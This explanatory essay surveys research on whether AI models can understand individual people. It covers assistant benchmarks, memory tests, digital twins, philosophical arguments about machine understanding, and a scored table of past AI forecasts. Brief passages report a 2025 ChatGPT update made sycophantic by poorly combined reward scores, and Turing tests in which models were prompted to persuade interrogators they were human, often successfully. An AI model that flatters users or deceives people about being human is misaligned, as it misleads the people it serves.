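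Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven models. It completed 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but got everything right in only 47.7% of the tasks. It settled 76.3% of details correctly when the answer was in the log, and 51.3% when only Jordan knew it. Tasks had, on average, nearly one detail that only Jordan could supply, but Opus asked only about one question for every three tasks.

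The researchers also varied how much of the log the models could see. Without the log, a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, got about 35% of Jordan's habitual details right, presumably by guessing what most people would want. Showing it just the 50 most relevant events raised this to 63%, and showing it the full log raised it no further. So the history did supply missing information, as Liu and colleagues predicted.

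The history barely helped with details that only Jordan knew. It also made Qwen ask about fewer of them, 21.2% instead of 33.6%. Ning and colleagues read Qwen's reasoning and found that it often considered asking, but then settled on a guess or read too much into Jordan's past behaviour. Other mistakes came from not noticing that there was a choice to make. For example, when the request for a round trip gave no dates, one assistant kept the dates that the app had filled in.

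Prompting models to ask before they started work helped a great deal. The table shows the effect on Claude Sonnet 5.

| Measure | Usual behaviour | Told to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completely right | 39.2% | 53.8% |
| Details in the log that it got right | 74.2% | 73.9% |
| Details only Jordan knew that it got right | 41.5% | 82.0% |
| Times it questioned Jordan, per task | 0.24 | 1.37 |
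| Share of its questions that were necessary | 60.4% | 42.5% |

More than half of Sonnet's questions were now unnecessary, because the answer was in the log, the question was irrelevant, or Jordan had already answered it.

Models also made worse choices on tasks where Jordan's habits had changed than on the test as a whole, although they carried out the actions about as well as usual. In some of these tasks, Jordan had chosen window seats on most past flights but aisle seats in recent months.

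The test probably made Jordan's habits easier to learn than most people's, because the researchers revised the log wherever evidence of a preference was weak or mixed, until the preference was clear. They also report no scores for people doing the same tasks, so we can't tell from the results how far the models are from matching a friend who had seen the same log.

### Remembering facts and knowing a person

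Assistants that store their users' conversations are fairly good at recalling what people told them. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports scores of 68% to 85% for memory systems on LongMemEval, a test of whether they can answer questions about facts hidden in a long series of chats. But every answer on that test is something the user or the assistant literally said. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) finds that tests of long-term memory focus much more on retrieving facts than on combining or revising memories.

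People reveal a lot about themselves without stating it. Someone who asks for help with an email about a team lunch may show in passing that she avoids meat. In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) wrote conversations in which 1,000 invented people mostly reveal their preferences this way. They checked whether models used those preferences when answering later questions.

The OpenAI models tested, including GPT-5, scored only 37% to 48% in the paper's headline figures, though its fuller discussion gives 40% to 55% for the GPT-5 models. The models did worse when a person's preferences went against the stereotype for their background. This is better evidence for the "average user" problem than the supposedly constant 60% loss, because it shows that the models relied on what is typical even when the conversations indicated otherwise.

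Jiang and colleagues reduced the problem by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards for answers that suited the person. It reached 53%. A version that kept short notes on each person and updated them as it read reached 55%, and the notes took up about a sixteenth of the space of the full conversations.

*PersonaMem-v3*, a later test by Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), is based on real behaviour. They started from more than a million likes, shares, skipped posts and other actions on social media, and had GPT-5.5 write posts, private messages and chatbot conversations around them. To protect privacy, each artificial user was drawn from the pooled data of about ten people with similar interests. The test's 200 users are therefore not real individuals, so there was nobody to ask whether a system had understood them correctly.

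Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score, 53.7%, when it searched the records with software tools. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% when it read a user's entire history, typically about 400,000 tokens, and 49.4% when it used a running summary. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better with the summary, scoring 51.5% instead of 47.7%. These overall scores include tasks such as ranking posts for a feed, so they only loosely measure how well a system understands what someone says.

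One task in the set tests more directly whether a model understands what the user means, because the user vaguely describes something they once saw and wants to find it again. GPT-5.5 succeeded 48.8% of the time with the full history and 6.2% with the summary. It would probably have similar trouble with a request about "the place we went after the funeral" if the summary had left out the funeral. But the summary helped GPT-5.5 keep up with changes in preferences, raising its score from 73.1% to 79.7%.

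Even an accurate memory can do harm when an assistant uses it where it isn't relevant to the user's request. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that brings up a user's past interest in facial cosmetic surgery while recommending a hotel.

*According to Me* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that personal references were very hard for the systems it tested. The questions drew on about four years of personal photos, videos and emails, and some required combining several records or dealing with conflicting ones. The systems answered fewer than 20% of the hardest set correctly. They may have improved since the study appeared in March 2026, but the result shows that a high score for recalling facts from chats can be a poor predictor of how well a system answers questions like these.

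Personal common ground also includes what two parties have agreed. Suppose an assistant offers to start booking Priya's trains without checking with her first, and she changes the subject. She hasn't agreed to anything, so the assistant shouldn't treat that as standing permission. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested memory programs on proposals like this. When users did not take up the proposal, 77% of the memories kept by a program called LangMem still recorded it as the user's general preference. Another program, Mem0, made this mistake in only 10% of the memories it kept, so the fault isn't inherent in storing a history. But a false memory could affect every later conversation, and users may never see it.

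### Predicting people's answers

Some developers have built "digital twins", models meant to answer as a particular person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested them in 19 studies. To make each twin, they gave GPT-4.1 one participant's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and other matters. Then they asked the participants and their twins new questions, such as whether they would share a certain news article, and compared the answers on 164 measures.

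The researchers used two scores. Accuracy is one minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Correlation shows whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. It is zero if there is no relationship and one if the relationship is perfect.

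| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of answers made the twins better at telling people apart, but hardly made their predictions of each person's answers more accurate. Peng and colleagues explain how both can be true. If two people answer 2 and 4, a model that predicts 3 for both and a model that predicts 3 and 5 are both off by one each time, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

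On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of the same model with no personal information than to those of the people they copied. They also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 measures. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. An earlier study built twins from two-hour interviews and reported more encouraging results. However, its data are not public, and Peng and colleagues could not tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

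A digital twin has to predict what someone thinks about a subject she hasn't mentioned. Understanding a remark is a different task, because the listener has her words and can ask what she meant. Priya's best friend might have no idea how she'd rate a hiring algorithm and still know exactly what she means by "it's fine". The twin studies are relevant here because they show that models stay close to the average person despite a lot of evidence about an individual. An assistant with the same tendency would misread people whenever their habits were unusual and their words were ambiguous.

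### Passing for someone's friend

Imitating how a person talks is a different task. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Personal Imitation Game, a version of the Turing test in which a judge chats by text with someone they know and with an impersonator, then decides which is which. In the human version, groups of three friends took turns as judge, target and impersonator, and judges chose correctly in 17 of 30 rounds.

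The researchers then built a system to impersonate their lead author. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model by 2026, and drew on ten years of his messages, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. His friends judged the impersonations without knowing that a machine was involved. They chose the system over another friend pretending to be him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the author himself over the system in 13 of 20.

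These samples are too small to show whether the judges did better than guessing. If they were guessing, a result at least as lopsided as 7 out of 10 would occur 34% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 13 out of 20 would occur 26% of the time. The human judges' 17 out of 30 is also consistent with guessing. If judges can pick out the author in 65% of rounds, a study would need roughly 90 independent rounds to have a good chance of showing it.

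The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. They recognised the author's phrases and emojis in the system's messages, but some thought it overdid them. One friend identified the real author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The system received the same exchange but didn't respond to it. It had copied his style without using what he and his friends had in common. To understand him, an assistant would need to catch the reference to New Orleans, but it wouldn't need to write like him.

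Privacy limits how much of this shared history a system can use. The author's archive included messages from 2,949 other people who had not explicitly agreed to take part, so he removed sensitive conversations and replaced names with codes before giving the system the archive. Wellyanto and colleagues note that removing names can stop a system from recalling useful information. They also report that OpenAI released a plugin in August 2026 that lets ChatGPT read a user's Apple Messages, and that critics objected on behalf of the users' correspondents. The researchers want messaging platforms to let those people refuse. If all the author's correspondents had refused, the system would have had only the 38.9% of messages he wrote himself.

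## Could there be a reason it can never be done?

The obstacles described so far are practical, and developers can hope to overcome them all. Assistants ask too few questions, their summaries leave out important events such as a funeral, and a user's friends may not want software reading their messages. Since 1960, however, several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that machines face a more basic obstacle to understanding people.

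An argument that it can never be done might rule out useful behaviour, parity with a human listener, or only "real" understanding behind the behaviour. Carpenter forecast behaviour, so a proof that machines never really understand anyone would not refute his forecast.

### Knowing enough about the world

The oldest of these arguments is about translation. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, told a very short story about a boy called John who is looking for his toy box. John finds it, the narrator adds, "The box was in the pen," and John is very happy. A pen can be a thing to write with or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the enclosure at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so. He reasoned like this:

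1. The neighbouring words don't settle which kind of pen it is. Readers decide because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are.
2. Other sentences depend on other facts, so a translating machine would need a "universal encyclopedia".
3. Nobody could supply one, because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.
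4. So a machine can't match a qualified translator unless a person corrects its work.

Bar-Hillel realised that people infer most of these facts rather than store them. He accepted that a machine might conceivably do the same, but he knew of no serious proposal for how. His argument therefore depends on machines having no way to acquire knowledge of the world unless somebody writes it all down for them. Pretraining turned out to provide another way, because people who know the size of a playpen leave traces of that knowledge in what they write, and a model picks some of it up by learning to predict their words.

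A model that understands the pen sentence today proves little, because writers on AI have quoted it for decades and the model may have read the answer. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a fairer test using pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big in the first sentence and too small in the second, and the reader has to say what "it" is. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2019 several systems built on language models had scored above 90% after further training on problems of this kind.

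Translation has improved too. Lenci wrote in 2023 that machine translation had reached professional quality for many types of text. That leaves some types out, and Bar-Hillel thought translators would have to check a machine's work as long as hard sentences turned up even occasionally. He confined his 1960 prediction to "the foreseeable future", and it held for decades. In 1962 he went further and said that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified translators, even for scientific texts. This now looks wrong, although he also thought the field was unlikely to progress without a radical change of approach, and the approach has since changed radically.

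One of Bar-Hillel's warnings has held up better. A translation program could use a special glossary for each field, giving a Russian word in a chemistry paper its usual chemical meaning. He pointed out that when the word meant something else, the program would produce a sentence that made sense but was wrong, and an editor might not notice. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same kind of mistake when it took literal uses of idioms as figurative. Bar-Hillel also expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the first four-fifths.

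### Background that nobody writes down

Bar-Hillel thought of background knowledge as facts, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that much of it is not. Someone who walks into a restaurant knows how to behave there without consulting a list of facts about restaurants, and what she notices depends on whether she is hungry or in a hurry.

Suppose a programmer tried to write all this down. The program would need a rule for deciding which facts matter when someone says "it's cold in here", then a rule for deciding when that rule applies, and so on without end. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs and share a way of life, so some things simply matter to them. A program made of facts and rules has none of these, so he concluded that it could not understand everyday situations as people do.

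Terry Winograd, the namesake of Levesque's test, reached a similar view after working in AI himself. In the early 1970s he was famous for SHRDLU, a program that could discuss and rearrange simulated toy blocks. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Winograd and Fernando Flores imagined someone asking whether there is any water in the refrigerator and being told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to a thirsty person. A better definition of "water" wouldn't help, because the same answer might be sensible if the person wanted to know why the refrigerator was damp.

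These are good arguments against writing the background down, but a machine might still *learn* it. Carpenter's argument for learning from examples starts from the same premise. Siri and the old Alexa, with their fixed lists of intents, had roughly the trouble Dreyfus would have expected.

Dreyfus discussed machine learning in the introduction to the 1992 edition of his book. He accepted that a neural network doesn't need explicit rules. But he thought it would generalise from experience as people do only if it shared their needs, desires and emotions, and had a body much like theirs.

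If he was right, learned systems should keep misreading people in ways that other people don't, and the evidence for that is mixed. Text written by people who have been thirsty is probably enough to stop a language model from giving the eggplant answer. Yet models did worse than people at interpreting silences and gestures, and missed the Tamil mother's invitation to her guests. The lack of a body would explain these failures, but a shortage of written examples would explain them equally well, and developers can do something about that shortage.

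Winograd and Flores also objected that a computer can't commit itself to anything. They saw speaking as a way of taking on commitments, as when someone promises to phone. An assistant might never misread anyone and still be unable to make a promise in this sense, though the company that runs it could.

### Symbols and what they stand for

John Searle's argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is about understanding itself. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the characters by shape against his rules and passes back the characters they prescribe. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean.

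Searle later put the argument in steps:

1. A program deals with symbols only by their form.
2. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things.
3. Dealing with symbols by their form is not enough to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The usual reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't, much as a person understands Chinese although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. His critics say this assumes the third step, which they dispute.

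Others ask why machines should have to meet a standard that people don't. We decide that a friend understands without inspecting her thoughts. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises a recent argument of this kind. Its proponents say that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models already provide.

We can judge Carpenter's forecast without settling this. Searle assumed from the start that the room could converse like a native speaker, so his argument can't be a reason to expect that machines never will.

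Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied a related idea to language models. They separated the form of language, such as the marks on a page, from its meaning. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of things people might intend to communicate with them, meaning is a relation

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

or a set of pairs that match expressions with intents. To understand an expression is to get from it to the intent, which is close to recovering speaker meaning. Text contains only the expressions, and most intents concern things outside language. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

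They illustrated this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply convincingly just by admiring the idea. Then she writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what she can do with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and can't help.

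Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller expected a system's lack of understanding to show in its behaviour. They tried the message about the bear on GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, and got useless answers. People have written so much about bears that a current assistant has far more to draw on than the octopus, which had only the small talk of two islanders.

Their definition also allows a more direct test. In the number game described earlier, where the researchers knew the intent behind each clue, the strongest models recovered it about as accurately as people did. A defender of the octopus argument could answer that it doesn't cover these models, because developers had trained them further with human feedback after pretraining. That is a fair answer, but it means the argument doesn't apply to the assistants people use either.

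There is also a philosophical reply. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. People know what "dragon" means without having met one, because they know that dragons are large, breathe fire and guard treasure. A model could learn such relations from text. Piantadosi and Hill say researchers would have to examine how the model's internal states relate to one another to find out whether it has, because knowing that it was trained to predict words is not enough.

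In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen draw on a philosophical tradition about how words connect to things. Saul Kripke, who belongs to that tradition, pointed out that someone whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is false can still be talking about Peano, because the name reached her through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. The words in a model's training text have histories of this kind too, so Mandelkern and Linzen see good reason to think that a model's words can refer to things it has never encountered. It is harder to say whether a model belongs to the community of speakers. If it does, the octopus might be referring to bears when it uses the word, even though it couldn't help someone facing one.

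### Can mathematics describe a conversation?

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, reject what Searle took for granted. They deny that a machine could ever converse as people do, so their argument is the one most directly opposed to Carpenter's claim. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They reason as follows:

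1. A computer can reproduce a type of behaviour only by running a mathematical model of it.
2. The known types of model need a process that is regular in certain ways, or else a large enough stock of similar examples to learn from.
3. Human dialogue offers neither.
4. So no program can master human dialogue in its full generality.

Landgrebe and Smith give three reasons for saying that dialogue offers neither. It doesn't meet the conditions of any known mathematical model. It varies as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough of it. And recordings leave out how listeners interpreted what was said, which is what a machine would need to learn. Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss learning from use, saying that records from Siri and Alexa are "of zero utility" for their purposes because those records only show people talking to machines.

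In Landgrebe and Smith's example, Mary says something in the seventh round of a conversation that depends on a remark from the third. Her comment reminds Jack of an experience she knows nothing about, and his answer surprises her, although it makes perfect sense to him. Landgrebe and Smith call such remarks "erratic" and compare them to the decay of a radioactive atom, which doesn't depend on what happened before.

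The comparison doesn't help Landgrebe and Smith much. They themselves mention radioactive decay as something equations describe well. Nobody can say when a particular atom will decay, but physicists can predict very accurately how many of a trillion atoms will. Landgrebe and Smith's point about the third round counts against models that look only at the previous step, but a language model takes in the whole conversation so far. Neither the model nor Mary can see Jack's memories, but Mary doesn't have to predict his answer to talk to him. She only needs to reply sensibly to it, and she can ask what he means.

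Landgrebe and Smith also made several claims in 2019 that later systems have tested. One is about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding actions that score well.

| Claim in 2019 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Chatbots give bland and evasive replies because they copy exchanges from their training data. | Language models usually reply to what the user actually asked, including requests in new wordings. |
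| Chatbots become less coherent as a conversation goes on. | This is partly true. Models still do worse when instructions arrive in pieces, though newer ones lose little on some programming tasks. |
| Reinforcement learning can't produce convincing dialogue, because nobody can define a suitable score. | OpenAI trained ChatGPT with scores based on human feedback. In 2025 a poor combination of scores made it sycophantic. |
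| What is implicit in a dialogue can't be fully derived from the words. | In January 2023 Lenci asked ChatGPT what Mary meant by "Tomorrow, you have an exam", and it explained that she wanted John to study instead of going out. Models still miss many hints. |

The claim about implicit meaning is true if "fully" means in every case, but then it is true of human listeners too.

These results weaken Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning more than their conclusion. They require a machine to speak aloud, see the person it is talking to and keep up its side of the conversation for any length of time, without the person ever having to make a special effort because it is a machine. Current assistants don't meet this standard, since having to open a new chat and restate everything is such an effort. But Landgrebe and Smith argued on mathematical grounds that the obstacles were insurmountable, and systems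 have since got well past some of them using mathematics that already existed.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the argument in terms of ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, money grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who starts with £100, wins once and loses once has £90. Over a long game, nearly every player loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, while a few very lucky players keep the average up.

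Training a model reduces its average error on past examples. The mathematical guarantee that the error will stay low on new examples assumes that the new examples come from the same distribution as the past ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are not ergodic and never stop changing, so the assumption always fails.

Landgrebe and Smith may well be right that there is no guarantee that what a machine learned from the past will serve it in a new conversation, but that doesn't mean it will fail. People also learn from the past, and they have no such guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to such situations "without any preparation", and they call this intelligence. But they don't show that only a brain could do it. In their 2019 paper, they even allow that something with different biology could come to hold convincing conversations,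 if it had real intentions and could evolve as humans did.

Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case against people who claim to have proved that a conversational machine is achievable. One such proof starts from the idea that the brain is a physical system and that a computer can simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that somebody would first have to know the state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. Another proof relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. The theorem doesn't establish that training will find the right network, or that conversation is a fixed function in the first place. So neither proof shows that a conversational machine is achievable. But developers built language models without simulating a brain, and they can find out whether the next one understands people better by building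 and testing it.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, and that a perfect model may not be necessary. Smith seems to accept part of this, since he said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that getting past the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. The second objection matters more here, because people constantly misunderstand one another and clear it up, and an assistant that understood people as well as an attentive stranger does would do the same.

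*Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* argues that they use "emulated" in two senses, one about types and one about particular cases. In conversation, the first means holding the kind of conversation a person could hold, and the second means reproducing exactly what Priya would say next. Complexity is a serious obstacle to reproducing her exact words, but an assistant only has to understand what she means.

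Since ChatGPT, Landgrebe and Smith have also made a different kind of objection. In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, they say that such systems don't understand the prompts they receive, because "they do not know anything". This objection is much closer to Searle's, and no conversation could refute it. Their 2026 paper does make a new prediction that could fail, that machines won't cope with sequences of words absent from their training material. Taken literally, it has already failed, since almost any long conversation is such a sequence. If they mean sequences of a very different *kind*, they need to say how different before anyone can test the prediction.

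### Are today's methods the wrong ones?

A weaker objection is that machines could learn to understand people, but not as developers now build them. Boris Katz of MIT made it in an interview, *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed* (Knight, 2019). Katz developed START, a system that answered questions in ordinary language, in the 1980s. He was both proud of Siri and Alexa and embarrassed by them, and called such programs "so incredibly stupid".

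Katz thought that statistical systems can act as if they were intelligent by capturing regularities in what people say, because people keep saying the same things. Children learn differently, because they can see and touch what people are talking about, and no parent expects a baby to learn to talk from an encyclopedia. He wanted researchers to draw on what psychology and neuroscience have found about human learning.

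Katz's example of what machines couldn't do was a sentence like Levesque's, about a book that won't fit in a red box "because it is too small". Within the year, language models were getting more than 90% of such sentences right, and they had learned mostly from text. Katz was right that a machine doesn't learn as a baby does, and right about the assistants of 2019. But his remark about the crib concerns how an ability is learned, and two learners can acquire the same ability in different ways. Language models seem to make up for being unable to touch things by learning from far more text than any child could read.

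Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was later chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known critic of present methods. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, but he denies that language models will get them there. He has given two main reasons, each with some arithmetic.

One possible reason, put forward by Yann LeCun, is that text contains too little of the world. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that about 20 megabytes a second reach the brain through the eyes. That comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, about fifty times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text that a large language model learned from at the time. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of what someone needs to follow a conversation. Children blind from birth miss nearly all of those 10¹⁵ bytes and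 still grow up to understand what people say to them. They do have touch, hearing and company, so their case is stronger evidence against relying on the byte count than against LeCun's general point.

The other reason is that a language model writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, then the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is

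(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* at 1%, this is 37% after 100 tokens and under 1% after 500. Current models write correct answers much longer than that, so either *e* is tiny or the assumptions are wrong. The assumption about recovery is the doubtful one, because both the model and the user can notice and correct a mistake. LeCun does have a point about conversations, though. The assistant that kept improving Priya's roast lamb went wrong in its first reply and never recovered.

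LeCun's alternative, set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), is a system with a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what would happen if the system acted. The system would learn largely from video and other sensory data. It would predict an abstract description of the scene rather than every detail, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, and it would plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

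Such a system might be better at running a kitchen, and perhaps at following someone who talks while cooking. But an assistant may not need it to understand people as well as a stranger does, because LeCun's target is general intelligence, which includes skills that have little to do with interpreting remarks. If he is right, progress in interpretation may slow until developers change their methods. That would be a reason to push a forecast back and to doubt that more conversations with users would speed up progress.

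### Which arguments bear on a forecast

One way to sort these arguments is by whether any transcript, however good, would change their proponents' minds. No transcript would change Searle's, because his argument already assumes a perfect one. Nor would a transcript affect the claim that a computer can't commit itself to a promise, or that a language model knows nothing. People may care a great deal about these claims, for instance when deciding whether to confide in an assistant. But the claims would stand even if assistants understood every remark made to them, so they have no bearing on when assistants will reach that point.

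Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus, Bender and Koller, and Landgrebe and Smith (2019) all expected machines to get things wrong that people get right. Their arguments are relevant to a forecast, but machines now do several of the specific things they supposedly couldn't, which should lower anyone's confidence in "never". None of the arguments gives a good reason why an assistant couldn't match an attentive stranger at understanding what people mean. Matching an old friend is harder, but mainly because the friend has information the assistant lacks, and the assistant can get some of that by asking.

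## How have earlier forecasts turned out?

Since 1950, people have been forecasting when this capability will arrive. Their record gives some idea of how much to trust a figure like Carpenter's ten years, but it is hard to score because many forecasters never said what would count as success.

### Nine dated forecasts

The table lists nine forecasts about machines that converse, translate or have common sense. Hinton's comes from The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015), and the last two come from the 2017 iTnews article. In all three, the timescale is the reporter's paraphrase.

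| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Clear enough to score? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | In about fifty years, an average interrogator will have at most a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes | About 2000 | Yes | Missed, but met by 2025 |
| Turing, 1952 | It will take "at least 100 years" before a machine stands a chance with no questions barred | Not before 2052 | Partly | Probably too cautious |
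| Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, 1962 | The quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified translators | Never | Partly | Too cautious for many types of text |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | In three to eight years, a machine will have "the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1978 | Yes, because the miss was so large | Missed |
| Douglas Lenat, mid-1980s | "Over the coming decade", his team will build a database of everyday knowledge that makes programs less brittle | Mid-1990s | Partly | The team built a database, but programs still lacked common sense |
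| Mitch Kapor, 2002 | No computer will pass a Turing test by 2029 | End of 2029 | Yes | Open |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2015 | Computers will have "common sense" within a decade | May 2025 | No | Right on some readings |
| James Canton, 2017 | General conversational AI will be everywhere in two to five years, or sooner | July 2022 | Partly | Narrowly missed |
| Rollo Carpenter, 2017 | People will converse with machines as if they were intelligent within ten years | July 2027 | No | Open, or already true on a loose reading |

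Turing's 1950 forecast is easy to score because it gives a percentage, a time limit and an approximate year. He expected the computers to have about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes. A good home computer had that much memory in 2000, so he was right about the hardware, but no program of the time met his standard. The models that eventually met it were far larger. One of them, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 binary digits each take up more than 6,000 times the storage Turing expected.

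In a BBC radio discussion two years later, the mathematician Max Newman suggested it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed and said it would take at least 100 years. That is at least half a century later than his 1950 forecast, probably because he was thinking of a different standard. In 1950 he asked only that the machine fool about three interrogators in ten.

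*Life* magazine quoted Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, as predicting that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person by 1978. He maintained that the magazine had misquoted him. The forecast has no precise criterion, but it can still be judged wrong because no machine in 1978 came close to that level.

Lenat's project, Cyc, tried to write down the "universal encyclopedia" that Bar-Hillel had thought nobody could supply. Lenat's forecast was a plan of work, and the project carried it out insofar as Cyc came to contain millions of statements about everyday life. But the statements didn't give other programs the understanding they were meant to provide.

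The forecast by Hinton, a neural network pioneer then at Google, is harder to score because he didn't say how to tell whether a computer had common sense. Language models were good at Levesque's trophy-and-suitcase sentences by 2019, which would count in his favour. Yet in 2026 leading models still often took literal uses of idioms as figurative. Hinton was more specific about irony, which he said was "going to be hard to get". That was a fair description of the next decade. On average, the models Cao and colleagues tested still struggled with sitcom irony, though the best one outscored people.

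Hinton also explained where he thought the progress would come from. A program would give each word a list of numbers that set its position in a space of meanings, and training would adjust those positions until related words had related positions. The numbers for Paris, minus those for France, plus those for Italy, roughly equal the numbers for Rome. A sentence becomes a path through this space, and the program can reduce that path to a single list of numbers, called a "thought vector". Language models also represent text as long lists of numbers learned from data. Hinton has turned out to be closer about the cause of the improvement than Carpenter, who expected it to come from records of conversations with a machine.

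Canton's forecast probably looked the least sensible of the three at the time, but it only narrowly missed. Its five years ran from July 2017 to July 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Such assistants took longer to be everywhere, so on a strict reading the forecast missed by more.

### Can machines pass for people?

Forecasters have often used Turing tests as a criterion, partly because the tests produce a number. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) followed Turing's design closely. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, both trying to seem human, and has up to five minutes to decide which is the person. The researchers ran 1,023 of these games with 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people who take part in studies online.

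The researchers prompted all the language models with the information that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, the researchers also told two of the models to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

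| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A score of 50% would mean that interrogators could not tell the machine from a person. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored well above that, so interrogators usually found it more convincing than the real person. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators can only judge how well each party fits their idea of a human, and that the model may have fitted it better. The people had no coaching, and might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

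In 1950, Turing predicted that in 50 years interrogators would pick a machine as the human at least 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached that figure overall, even without being told to adopt a persona, although they fell slightly short with undergraduates. Turing's prediction came true, but it took about 75 years.

The typical five-minute game contained only eight messages. The researchers later ran 396 games of 15 minutes each, using the same persona. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators picked GPT-5 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

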